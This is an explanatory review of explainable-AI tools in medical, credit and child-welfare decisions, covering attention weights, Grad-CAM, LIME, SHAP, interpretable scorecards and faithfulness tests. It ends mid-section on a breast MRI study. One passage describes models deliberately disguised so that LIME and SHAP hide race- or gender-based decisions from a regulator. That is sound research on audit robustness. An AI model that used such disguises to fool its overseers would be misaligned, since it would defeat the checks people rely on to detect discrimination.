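# Attention-based and interpretability tools in medical, financial and public decisions: how they are used and how well they hold up

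## What the tools are and what they are asked to do

Explainable AI is the branch of machine learning that tries to make a model's predictions understandable to people. Hospitals, lenders and public agencies encounter it mainly in decision-support software, which gives a prediction or recommendation to a person who, at least formally, makes the decision. Many of the models used are neural networks or large collections of decision trees, with too many internal numbers for anyone to follow. Developers therefore add an explanation to the output, such as colours over an image, a list of factors or a paragraph of text. The explanation needs to be checked separately, because a model can be right about a patient while the explanation misdescribes how the model reached its prediction.

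### Three decisions

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026), a review of more than 100 studies, defines several of its terms through the example of a pathologist examining a digitised slide of prostate tissue. The software proposes Gleason grade 4 (the Gleason scale rates how abnormal the glands look) and lays a heatmap over the slide, brightest over the tissue that supposedly supports the grade. The pathologist can accept the grade, or override it, record the disagreement in the report and trigger a review.

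US law entitles a refused loan applicant to specific reasons. The lender can state them in the refusal letter, which lawyers call an adverse action notice, or use the letter to tell the applicant of the right to request them within 60 days. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, publishes templates for these letters. Its *Sample Form C-3* (2022), for refusals by a credit-scoring system, lists example reasons that include the applicant's type of occupation, too few bank references and the number of recent credit enquiries. The CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* forbids the lender to tick the nearest reason on the list if the real factor was a different one. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted, so it can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that the residence was too short.

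*Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in one county, reproduces the display a child-protection worker sees when looking up a report of possible neglect. In this example, three children have risk scores of 16, 15 and 17. The 17 appears prominently at the top, and a chart shows the share of children at each score whom the agency removes from home within two years. The display does not list the factors behind the 17.

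Researchers in this field have most closely studied the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which a Pennsylvania county uses on its child-welfare hotline. *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021) describes how hotline staff take a call, look up the family in the county's records, consider the tool's score, and then either close the report or send it for investigation. The records contain hundreds of data elements, and according to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), the county introduced the score because staff could not use them systematically unaided. Staff still make the decision. According to Allegheny County's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019), they agreed with the tool on 61 percent of the reports it had flagged for investigation by default. However, they knew little about how the tool produced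 its score. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites earlier research in which screeners found the tool unreliable and made a collaborative "game" of working out its behaviour.

### The families of tool

Attention weights come from inside the model. A tissue slide is too large for a network to process whole, so software cuts it into $K$ patches, and a network turns each patch $k$ into a short list of numbers, $h_k$. Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018), in *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*, combine the patches in a weighted average:

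$$z=\sum_{k=1}^{K} a_k h_k, \qquad a_k=\frac{\exp(s_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(s_j)}, \qquad s_k = w^\top \tanh(V h_k)$$

Training sets the values of $w$ and $V$. The middle expression is the softmax function, which turns any set of raw scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Three patches with raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 get weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A final layer turns $z$ into a probability of cancer. Colouring each patch by its $a_k$ produces the heatmap.

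The formula limits what a reader can infer from the colours. The weights have no sign, so a bright patch may have pushed the probability up or down. They are also relative, so they add up to 1 even on a healthy slide, where some patch is still the brightest. Ilse and colleagues themselves call the weights a proxy for patch-by-patch scores.

Language models use a more general version. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer, the network design in which every word of a text draws on the others through

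$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Here each row of $Q$ (a "query") represents a word whose output is being computed, the rows of $K$ ("keys") determine how well each other word matches it, and the output is again a weighted average, this time of the rows of $V$ ("values"). The constant $d_k$ is the length of a key. The encoder of the original transformer had six layers with eight such operations in each, so it produces 48 sets of weights for a single sentence, and anyone displaying "the" attention has to choose among them or merge them. Vaswani and colleagues mention interpretability only as a possible "side benefit" of the design.

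Gradient heatmaps are instead based on how much the score for a diagnosis would change if a signal inside the network changed slightly. The best-known method is Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016). The last convolutional layer of an image network holds a stack of feature maps, small grids that respond to different visual patterns. Grad-CAM computes the gradient of the class score with respect to every cell, averages the gradients within each map to get one weight per map, and adds the weighted maps together. It then sets negative totals to zero, so the heatmap doesn't show evidence against the diagnosis. The heatmap is coarse, with 14 by 14 cells for one of the networks in the paper, and software stretches it over the full image.

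Attribution methods score each input for its influence on one prediction, and many of them need no access to the model's internals. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which makes thousands of altered copies of a case by deleting words or greying out image regions, and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple linear formula to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. In the paper's example, a model predicts that a patient has flu, and LIME shows the doctor that sneezing and headache counted for the prediction and the absence of fatigue counted against it. The formula holds only for cases close to that patient's, and if the model is highly nonlinear even there, no linear formula will describe it well.

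Shapley values, which practitioners usually compute with the SHAP software, begin from a reference case, typically the average prediction when the model knows nothing about the person. The method adds the person's features one at a time, notes how the prediction moves at each step, and averages every feature's effect over all possible orders. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, write the result as

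$$f(x)=\phi_0+\sum_{i}\phi_i$$

where $\phi_0$ is the reference prediction and $\phi_i$ the share that falls to feature $i$. The shares account exactly for the gap between the reference and the person's own score, which suits a lender who must list reasons. But ten features can come in more than 3.6 million orders. Software therefore approximates, often on the assumption that features vary independently of each other, and that is a poor description of income and debt.

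An interpretable model needs no such additions, because people can read its formula. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) prints a scorecard for the risk of arrest within three years of release from prison. Release between the ages of 18 and 24 adds a point, release at 40 or over subtracts one, and three other items concern prior arrests. Readers can therefore see the whole effect of age. With no other points, someone in the younger group scores 1, which means a risk of 50.0 percent, and someone in the older group scores −1, which means a risk of 11.9 percent.

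Similar-case retrieval shows the user the earlier patients or applicants that the model rates as most similar to the current one, along with their outcomes. The user still has to guess which similarities the model relied on. Related methods describe a prediction using concepts familiar to specialists, such as necrosis or a particular gland pattern.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have reversed the decision. In the standard example, from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), an applicant refused a loan on an income of £30,000 would have got it on £45,000. The method looks for the smallest change to the inputs that produces the other result while everything else stays constant. Several changes would usually reverse the decision, and the measure of "smallest" determines which one the applicant hears about.

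Written rationales are reasons in ordinary language that a language model gives for its own answer or another model's. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) point out in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that training a text generator on explanations people wrote rewards human-sounding reasons but does not guarantee that they match the computation behind the answer.

In medicine, most explanation tools are add-ons that explain a model after its training. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025) examined 31 evaluations with clinicians and other users, and more than 80 percent of them used add-ons such as SHAP and Grad-CAM.

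### Who uses an explanation, and for what

Developers use these tools to look for faults in their models. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a text classifier that sorted messages from online discussion groups into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94 percent accuracy on held-out data. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which appeared only because of how the messages were formatted. "Posting" occurred in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those belonged to the atheism class. An explanation that looks senseless is the useful kind for finding faults, provided that it accurately reflects how the model works.

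A doctor, loan officer or caseworker has to accept or reject one piece of advice, often quickly. An explanation helps them do this if it looks different when the model is wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg use a thought experiment to show that such an explanation need not be a true account of the model. Suppose a text heatmap highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust the model's advice when punctuation is highlighted, and their decisions would improve, although the highlights have nothing to do with the model's reasoning. A developer who took the same heatmap as a true account of the model would look for faults in words that the model never relied on.

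People affected by a decision have different needs, of which Wachter and colleagues list three: to understand the decision, to contest it, and to learn what to change for next time. An applicant who wants to contest a decision needs to know which factors affected it, since an error in the file matters only if the model used it. To reapply, an applicant needs to know what they can realistically change. The mathematically smallest change that would alter the outcome can be useless, for example when it is a change in age, which the applicant can't control.

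Supervisors, such as a bank examiner, a hospital's safety board or a court, inspect the system as a whole. A faithful explanation of one refused application helps them little, because a model may handle that application properly but still handle those from a whole district badly. Supervisors need performance figures for each subgroup, known failure modes and documentation that lets someone else repeat the analysis. Innani and colleagues classify these as "transparency", a property of the deployed system that they distinguish from the explanation of any single output.

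### Faithfulness, plausibility and the terms around them

Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what drove the model's output. If a heatmap highlights certain glands but covering them doesn't change the predicted grade, the heatmap is probably unfaithful. Plausibility is how reasonable an explanation looks to a person, whether or not it is faithful. A pathologist will find a heatmap over malformed glands plausible and one over the edge of the slide implausible, but the second may still be faithful, since the model may have used the edge.

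An explanation can reproduce a model's predictions and still be unfaithful to how the model makes them. Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the data, so a second model built to imitate the first could do well with the rule that a person will be arrested because they are black, though the first model does not use race. Jacovi and Goldberg say that giving a judge a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge will act on it. They also argue that people cannot rate an explanation's faithfulness by looking at it, since anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation.

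Plausibility and faithfulness may still be correlated in practice. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) compares the two for the written rationales of several language models on two reasoning datasets. It measures faithfulness using activation patching, in which researchers swap signals inside the model and observe the effect on its output. The correlation was positive, and stronger on one dataset than on the other. This is weak evidence for trusting a fluent rationale, because the sample was small, a limitation noted in the paper, and plausibility was judged by another language model, GPT-4o, rather than by people.

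An explanation is useful for decisions if people decide better with it than with the prediction alone, as when a radiologist catches more of the model's misses. This depends on who is deciding and where. Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues (2025) reviewed 82 user studies in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* and report that the field has no agreed way to measure usefulness. Over-reliance means following a model's advice when it is wrong, as when a loan officer turns down a creditworthy applicant because the low score came with a tidy list of reasons.

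Ground truth is the answer used to check a prediction or an explanation. For a suspicious shadow on a scan, it might be the biopsy result. Finance and child protection have no ground truth as reliable as that. A lender learns whether a loan went bad only if it made the loan. The chart on the child-protection screen counts removals from home, which the agency itself decides and which are an uncertain guide to harm.

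Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a model was built on and the cases it meets in use. Rudin describes a neural network for chest x-rays that was using the word "portable" in the image, which labels the type of x-ray machine. Such a model can lose accuracy when a hospital buys new equipment, even if its patients stay the same.

### Should anyone explain a black box at all?

Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions call for interpretable models, and that explaining a black box (a model too complicated to follow, or one that its owner keeps secret) makes matters worse. "Explanations must be wrong", she writes, because an explanation that matched the model everywhere would be equivalent to it, and nobody would need the original. She adds that if an explanation agrees with the black box in 90 percent of cases, users do not know whether theirs is among the other 10 percent. This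 argument is weaker, since anyone who can run both models can check whether they agree on a given case. It is harder to answer her point, illustrated with an example about race, that two models can agree on every case and still use different features. Heatmaps also show which pixels are relevant but not what the network does with them. Rudin prints two nearly identical maps for one photograph of a dog, one as evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute".

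She also argues that simple models usually do as well as complicated ones on tables of meaningful features. When she worked on failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 percent, and the larger gains came from understanding the results and repairing the data. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial score based on more than 130 factors that US courts use to estimate the risk of rearrest. On data from Broward County, Florida, three rules about age, sex and prior offences had error rates similar to those of COMPAS. A long questionnaire also leaves more room for mistakes. If clerks mistype 1 percent of 130 entries independently, about 73 percent of forms will contain at least one error. And a judge who cannot see the formula may not know that COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current charge, and so may fail to allow for it.

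The usual reply is that complex models predict better, and that worse predictions also harm people. Lundberg and Lee state that complex models often achieve the highest accuracy on large modern datasets, and Selvaraju and colleagues call a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability typical, but both give little evidence. Selvaraju and colleagues do report in the Grad-CAM paper that an older method, which simplified the network to produce heatmaps, raised classification error on a standard set of photographs from 30.4 to 33.4 percent. Rudin grants that deep learning brought large gains in computer vision, where an interpretable model is also harder to define, but she thinks some interpretability is possible there without losing accuracy.

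Some physicians doubt that explanations should be a condition of use. Innani and colleagues report that 37 experts convened by ESMO, a European society of cancer specialists, rated ground truth, performance and generalisability as essential for AI-based biomarkers, but explainability only as recommended. On this view, doctors can use a tool that has done well in clinical trials without an explanation of each prediction, much as they prescribe drugs whose mechanism they do not fully understand.

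The disagreement is narrower for any one kind of data. Credit files and child-welfare records are tables of meaningful features, and anyone who wants to use a black box on them has to justify it. Rudin suggests a modest way to do this, requiring organisations to report how well an interpretable model does on the same task. The case for black boxes is stronger for scans and free text. Jacovi and Goldberg treat the label "interpretable" as a claim to verify, and note that researchers once applied it to attention.

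### What each kind of evidence can establish

Proofs give the most general results but rest on the most assumptions. Lundberg and Lee, for example, prove that only one way of dividing a prediction among its features satisfies three stated conditions. The theorem applies to every model, but it does not establish whether a loan applicant should care about those conditions.

Tests on models provide direct evidence about faithfulness. A researcher removes the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and checks whether the output changes. The result applies only to that model and data. Refuting a method this way is easier than confirming it, because one clear counterexample shows that the method is not faithful everywhere.

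Comparing a heatmap with a known answer can test different things, depending on where the answer came from. A radiologist's outline of a tumour shows where the heatmap should point if the model uses the same evidence as a radiologist. If the model relies on scanner labels instead, a faithful heatmap would fail the comparison, even though it correctly shows what the model uses. When researchers plant a feature in the data and confirm that the model uses it, the same comparison does measure faithfulness.

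Only experiments with decision-makers can establish whether a tool is useful or whether people rely on it too much. These experiments range from simplified tasks with lay volunteers to real tasks with specialists. Specialists are expensive, and Gambetti and colleagues found that clinical studies typically had fewer than 25 clinicians. Better decisions in such an experiment are not evidence that the tool's explanations are faithful, as the punctuation example shows.

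Records of systems in use cover real cases, real pressure and distribution shift as it happens. But they seldom include a comparison group, so it is hard to separate the effect of an explanation from the effects of the score, the training or a change of manager.

Laws and rulings determine what an institution must do and who is accountable for a decision. They can also make a technical property a legal duty. For example, a US lender that is required to name the factors it actually used must in effect give a faithful explanation. Tests on the model are needed to check whether the lender's software provides one.

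## What proofs and constructed examples show

Researchers have built cases in which attention weights, Shapley values and LIME mislead, and for Shapley values they have proved that such cases exist throughout a broad family of models. These methods therefore aren't guaranteed to explain a model correctly. But a hospital or lender can't use these results to estimate how often the methods mislead in its own software, because researchers constructed the cases instead of sampling them at random from real use.

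### A bright patch that counts against the diagnosis

The attention network of Ilse and colleagues scores a tissue slide from a weighted average of its patches. If the final layer is linear, the score splits exactly into one contribution per patch (plus a constant, left out here):

$$s=\sum_k a_k e_k$$

Here $a_k$ is the attention weight and $e_k$ is an evidence score, meaning the score that the final layer would give to patch $k$ alone. Take a slide with three patches:

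| Patch | Attention weight | Evidence score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | −1 | −0.6 |
| 2 | 0.3 | +4 | +1.2 |
| 3 | 0.1 | +2 | +0.2 |

The total is 0.8, which the usual logistic function turns into a 69 percent probability of cancer. Patch 1 lowers the score, although it is the brightest on the heatmap and a pathologist would naturally take it for the suspicious tissue. Without it, the other two weights rescale to 0.75 and 0.25, the total rises to 3.5 and the probability to 97 percent. Without patch 2, which is half as bright as patch 1, the total falls to −0.57 and the probability to 36 percent, so the diagnosis depends on patch 2.

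Training can easily produce weights like these, since it rewards the right label for the slide and does not penalise a large weight on contrary evidence. In the linear case, a simple remedy is for software to colour each patch by its contribution, with one colour for evidence supporting the label and another for evidence against it. Many pathology networks apply further non-linear steps, so their scores no longer split into separate patch contributions. Sun, Tessier and colleagues (2025) point out in *Label-free Concept Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Histopathology* that patches with low attention can still contribute substantially in such networks. They also describe additive models, which are designed so that the score splits exactly by region.

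In *CAR-MIL*, Chraki, Marza and colleagues (2026) looked for the same problem in trained networks. They used sets of handwritten digits in which the label depends on whether the set contains an 8, a 9, both or neither, so they knew which images supported each label and which counted against it. The standard attention network scored 99.1 out of 100 on a common measure of labelling accuracy. Its attention also picked out supporting images fairly well, scoring 86.8, but the average of that score and its score for finding contrary images was only 53.1. The researchers had counted low attention as contrary evidence, which it was not designed to indicate, so the figure mostly confirms that the weights have no positive or negative sign. A network trained with a second set of weights for contrary evidence scored 89.7.

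### The dispute over attention

The three patches also show why different weights can produce the same prediction. Weights of 0.4, 0 and 0.6 give −0.4 + 0 + 1.2, which is again 0.8, but now patch 3 is the brightest and patch 2 is dark. Because the three weights must add up to 1 and reproduce one score, they can vary in only one direction. Under the same two constraints, the weights for a text of 179 words, the average length of the film reviews in the studies below, can vary in 177 independent directions.

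Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, asked how much this freedom matters in trained networks. They mainly used recurrent networks, which read a text word by word in both directions before the attention step. Two of their tasks used hospital discharge summaries of around 2,000 words each. One task was to tell whether the patient's record carried the code for diabetes, and the other was to tell whether a patient's anaemia was acute or chronic.

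"Attention is not Explanation" (Jain and Wallace, 2019) first compared attention with two other measures of a word's importance, the gradient and the change in output after deleting the word. On the hospital tasks the rank correlations were between 0.40 and 0.47, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Jain and Wallace then froze the rest of the network, shuffled the attention weights 100 times for each text and recorded the median change in the prediction. This change was often small, even where one word had held most of the weight. Finally, they searched for the attention weights that differed most from the originals while moving the prediction by no more than 0.01. In one negative film review, the word "waste" had a high weight. The search found weights that emphasised "was" instead, and the predicted probability of a positive review stayed at 0.01.

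Diabetes was a partial exception, because changing the attention weights did change the prediction when the network had predicted the disease. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words in such records almost always indicate diabetes, so the prediction does not hold without them.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied to Jain and Wallace that "existence does not entail exclusivity". A second set of weights that gives the same prediction does not make the first set a false explanation. They also objected to the experiment. A network computes its attention weights with parameters learned together with all its others, but Jain and Wallace had put in new weights by hand, separately for each text, and perhaps no trained network would produce them.

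They proposed four stricter tests:

- **Equal weights.** They fixed all attention weights at the same value and retrained. On two news datasets accuracy barely changed, so attention there had little to explain. On diabetes the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms into a number between 0 and 1, fell from 0.775 to 0.706.
- **Random starts.** They trained eight networks that differed only in their random starting values, to see how much attention varies without any interference. For patients without the diabetes code it already varied a great deal, which makes the alternative weights found for those patients less remarkable.
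- **A trained adversary.** They trained a complete second network to match the first one's predictions while keeping its attention as different as possible. A single set of parameters had to do this for every text.
- **Weights as a guide.** They gave the weights from one network to a much simpler model that sees each word without its neighbours, and measured how well that model then did.

The adversary succeeded on both hospital tasks. For diabetes, it matched the original's F1 score of 0.775, while its attention differed by 0.41 on a scale where weights with no overlap differ by about 0.69. For anaemia, its attention differed by 0.48, with no loss of accuracy. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that this supports the claim that attention is easy to manipulate, but they found that the text-by-text search had greatly exaggerated how easy it is.

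The last test favoured the original weights. These are the F1 scores of the simple model:

| Weights given to the simple model | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.888 |
| From the original network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.905 |
| From an adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.700 |

The film reviews give the cleanest comparison, because the adversary there was as accurate as the original network but its weights were still a poor guide. The diabetes adversary in this table was more extreme, and its own F1 score had dropped to 0.690, which may partly explain why its weights were a poor guide. On anaemia, the adversary's weights worked as well as the original's.

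The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Jain and Wallace showed that a heatmap alone is not enough to infer that the network made its prediction because of the highlighted words. They did not show that trained weights are arbitrary, and the guide test is good evidence that they aren't. But weights that help a different model must mark words that are informative about the disease, and Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves describe this kind of importance as "not model-dependent". The result is therefore more reassuring for a doctor looking for informative passages in a long record than for an auditor who has to know what one particular model used.

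How far the dispute applies to tissue slides depends on the network. In a recurrent network, the numbers representing a word already contain information from its neighbours, so a weight on "waste" is partly a weight on the words around it. When Jain and Wallace used a network that processes each word separately, the correlation between attention and gradients on the hospital tasks rose to 0.75–0.77. Ilse and colleagues' network also processes each patch separately, which should make its weights easier to interpret.

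Conversely, nearly identical attention can accompany different outcomes in language models. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined instructions not to use a certain word. The forbidden word received an average attention of 0.011 when the model used it anyway and 0.012 when the model complied, while the words "Do not" received 0.006 in both cases. These figures are averages over many attention operations, so a difference in only a few of them might not show up.

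Combining attention with gradients gives better results. In *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that this combination was the most faithful of six methods on hospital records. Developers still present plain attention weights as reasons for a model's predictions. In *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting*, Pawar, Palshikar and colleagues (2025) describe a tool that predicts which statutes apply to a legal case and uses the weights to pick out the sentences "most responsible" for each statute.

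### What Shapley values do not guarantee

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that conditions like those from which Lundberg and Lee derived Shapley values do not help with two questions people often ask of an attribution. Examples are whether a higher income would raise an applicant's score and whether a chest x-ray model responds to a watermark at all. Shapley values seem safer because they were derived from stated conditions, but those conditions do not make them reliable for either question.

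The theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between this person's score and the average score over the reference cases. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up a separate function of each feature, each attribution depends only on that feature's function. SHAP has both properties, and so does integrated gradients, which adds up the model's gradients along a straight path from a reference input to the actual one.

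Even in a model with one feature, an attribution may not show whether increasing that feature would raise the score. Suppose a lender scores applicants on income alone, the average score is 0.5, and an applicant with £30,000 scores 0.7. Completeness requires the attributions to add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the average, so income must get +0.2. It gets +0.2 whether the score rises or falls as income increases from £30,000, so an applicant who takes the plus sign to mean that more income would help could be wrong.

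The proof takes more work with many features, but the idea is similar. Bilodeau and colleagues show how to construct a model with any chosen attribution for a feature and any chosen behaviour near the applicant. They do this by changing the model's outputs for inputs far from the applicant's. This changes the reference average, and with it the attribution, but not the model's behaviour near the applicant.

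The construction assumes that the feature can vary around the applicant's value and that some of the reference cases lie outside the range in question. The family of models must also be flexible enough to behave in the chosen way near the applicant and follow straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size are flexible enough, but a linear scorecard is not, and its attributions do show how it responds to each feature. Collections of decision trees produce steps rather than sloping lines, so the theorem as stated does not cover them, though the income example also works for them.

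Now suppose that someone uses the attribution to decide between two descriptions of the model, such as "rising" and "falling". Sensitivity is the guaranteed rate of correct answers when the model is falling, and specificity the guaranteed rate when it is rising. The theorem states that

$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

A coin toss achieves 0.5 and 0.5, and no rule based on the attribution alone can guarantee anything better. Because the guarantee has to hold for the least favourable model in the family, the theorem does not show how often such rules fail on the models that lenders and hospitals actually train.

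Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, for a very simple family of one-feature curves with a randomly drawn coefficient, the sign of the attribution disagrees with the direction of the curve at least a quarter of the time. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, including one on credit approval, and compared the attributions with how the networks' outputs changed when a feature changed by up to 10 percent of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost all the experiments. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data. On images, every method performed close to guessing, but the researchers treated single pixels as features, whereas a radiologist would look at whole regions.

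Lundberg and Lee's shares still add up as claimed, but it is a mistake to use them to predict what would happen if a feature changed. Bilodeau and colleagues found this mistake in a published study of cancer trials, which concluded that eligibility criteria with Shapley values near zero had no effect on a trial's survival result. Effects that cancel out can also produce a value near zero.

Their alternative is to change the feature, run the model again and see how the output changes. This takes little computation for one feature. They calculate that about 20,000 runs for ten pixels of a watermark would detect a real response more than 90 percent of the time and never raise a false alarm, provided the model's output cannot jump too sharply. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

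Correlated features cause a separate problem. Suppose a model uses only income, and savings rise and fall exactly with income. An applicant's income puts the score 10 points above average. One version of SHAP treats the two features as independent and gives income all 10 points, but it has to run the model on combinations of income and savings that never occur. Another version accounts for the correlation and averages over the two orders in which the features can be added. Whichever feature is added first gets all 10 points, because it already reveals the other, so each gets 5 on average. Savings therefore receive half the credit in a model that doesn't use them. A US lender who copied these results into a refusal letter could name a factor that the model had not used.

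### Models built to look harmless

Unlike the earlier examples, *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) considers deliberate deception. In its scenario, a firm wants to use a discriminatory model and knows that a regulator will inspect it with standard explanation tools. Using data on 6,172 defendants in Florida, 1,994 US communities and 1,000 German loan applicants, the researchers built models that decided real cases by race or gender alone, and disguised them so that the explanations pointed to harmless features.

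LIME was easier to mislead than SHAP. In the simplest version of the disguise, LIME ranked a harmless feature first for every test case in the two criminal-justice datasets and for 91 percent of the loan applicants. With SHAP, the disguise removed race or gender from first place in 84 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the dataset. A second version, with two harmless features, did so in only about 70 percent. The models disguised to deceive SHAP also gave the same predictions as the original discriminatory models on only 75 to 91 percent of test cases.

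A regulator therefore cannot accept a clean LIME or SHAP report as proof that a model ignores race. The experiment is not evidence that any lender has disguised a model this way, and a firm would have to do so deliberately. The disguise also leaves the decisions largely unchanged. A model that classes defendants by race still produces very different results for each group, which a simple table of outcomes would show. Disguises designed for LIME did not work on SHAP, so using more than one tool helps somewhat. Researchers have since worked on countermeasures, including *SHLIME* (2025).

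Heatmaps over images can also be manipulated. Slack and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers altered heatmaps at will by changing the images too slightly for people to notice.

### Equally accurate models with different reasons

Even honest developers can get different reasons for the same decision when they train a model twice. Suppose applicants who have lived longer at their address have usually also been longer in their job. One model may learn to use length of residence and the other length of employment, and both may predict defaults equally well. A refused applicant would read "length of residence" in a letter based on the first model and "length of employment" in one based on the second, and each letter would be faithful to its model. Lenders can also get conflicting reasons from a single model by using different explanation methods.

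Wiegreffe and Pinter trained an adversarial network to emphasise different words from an existing network in the same discharge summaries, and it did so with the same F1 score for diabetes. Yadav and Subbian (2025), in *When Attention Fails*, found disagreement between networks that had not been trained to disagree. They trained 1,000 versions of one attention network to predict death and sort patients by severity from clinical measurements over time. The versions differed only in their random starting values, but their attention weights for the same patient were significantly inconsistent and did not concentrate on the same measurements at the same times.

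Yadav and Subbian conclude that attention is unreliable for explaining clinical decisions. That is right if a doctor takes the highlighted measurements as facts about the patient's illness, because a network trained from a different random start would have highlighted others. The conclusion is less clearly right for someone auditing one installed model. The 1,000 networks may have relied on different measurements, and if they did, faithful explanations would differ between them too. Only a test on each network could tell. In a hospital, retraining can change the explanation for a patient whose condition and predicted risk have stayed the same.

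## Tests of whether an explanation matches the model

Researchers have two main ways to check whether a heatmap matches the network it is meant to explain. They can remove the parts of the image that the heatmap marks as important and see how much the prediction changes, or they can scramble the network's parameters and see whether the heatmap changes. Neither test needs a specialist to mark the right answer on the image. In removal tests on tissue slides, attention heatmaps have often done little better than a random ranking, while a few other methods have done consistently well. But the scores depend on how the researcher removes part of an image.

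### Deletion and insertion

A deletion test measures the model's confidence in one diagnosis from the whole image, then removes patches in order of their heatmap scores, highest first, and runs the model again after each step. If the heatmap is faithful, confidence should fall quickly. An insertion test starts with an empty or blurred image and restores the highest-scoring patches first, so confidence should rise quickly if the heatmap is faithful.

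Suppose the software removes a quarter of the image at a time:

| Share of image removed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area under curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap order | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.375 |
| Random order | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.1 | 0.5625 |

The area under each quarter of the curve is its width, 0.25, times the average confidence at its two ends. For the heatmap order, the total is 0.175 + 0.1 + 0.0625 + 0.0375 = 0.375. This is 0.1875 lower than the area for the random order, and a lower area is better in a deletion test. Both curves start with the same full image and end with nothing left, so the entire difference comes from the order of removal.

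An area of 0.375 would be hard to interpret without the area from removing patches in random order, because some networks lose confidence whenever any patch is missing. Every heatmap gets a low area on those networks.

Deletion can also make important tissue look unimportant. In *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels*, Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia (2026) warn that this can happen with their own method, which masks one region at a time and searches in finer detail where the prediction changes. If a slide contains two tumours and either is enough for the diagnosis, masking one changes almost nothing. A full deletion test eventually removes both, but the early part of its curve will still be too flat.

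### Randomising the model's parameters

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, started from the simpler requirement that a heatmap meant to help people find faults in a model should depend on what the model has learned. A network stores what it has learned in its parameters, so they replaced these with random values, either throughout the network or in one layer at a time, and compared the new heatmap with the original. For a model as simple as $f(x)=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, the gradient explanation is the pair $(w_1, w_2)$, so changing the parameters always changes the explanation. In a companion test, they shuffled the training labels, trained the network again and checked whether its heatmaps changed.

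Some popular methods failed this test. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, reports that maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, a sharper relative of Grad-CAM, did not depend on the parameters or the training data. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), which applies the same test to a newer kind of network, gives the example of edge detectors, whose maps can look coherent but have nothing to do with the decision. An edge detector would trace the outline of a tumour even if the network had never learned to recognise tumours.

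The result of a sanity check also depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used constructed images with more than one object, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed on these images because its maps highlighted the right object and looked different from those of a random network. A method that fails on one dataset may therefore still be usable on another. Passing is also weak evidence that a method works, since its maps can change with the model's parameters and still highlight the wrong parts of the image.

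This test raises a further problem for attention. The network of Ilse and colleagues computes its attention weights before the final layer, so randomising only that layer would ruin the diagnoses but leave the heatmap unchanged.

### Seven heatmap methods on breast MRI

Whether a deletion test finds anything can depend on how patches are removed. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) used 1,022 MRI scans, each of one breast and labelled "no lesion", "benign" or "malignant". They trained a transformer on 792 scans, used 114 for validation and kept 116 for testing. The transformer reads each scan slice by slice and then combines the slices. Its accuracy on the test scans was 0.57.

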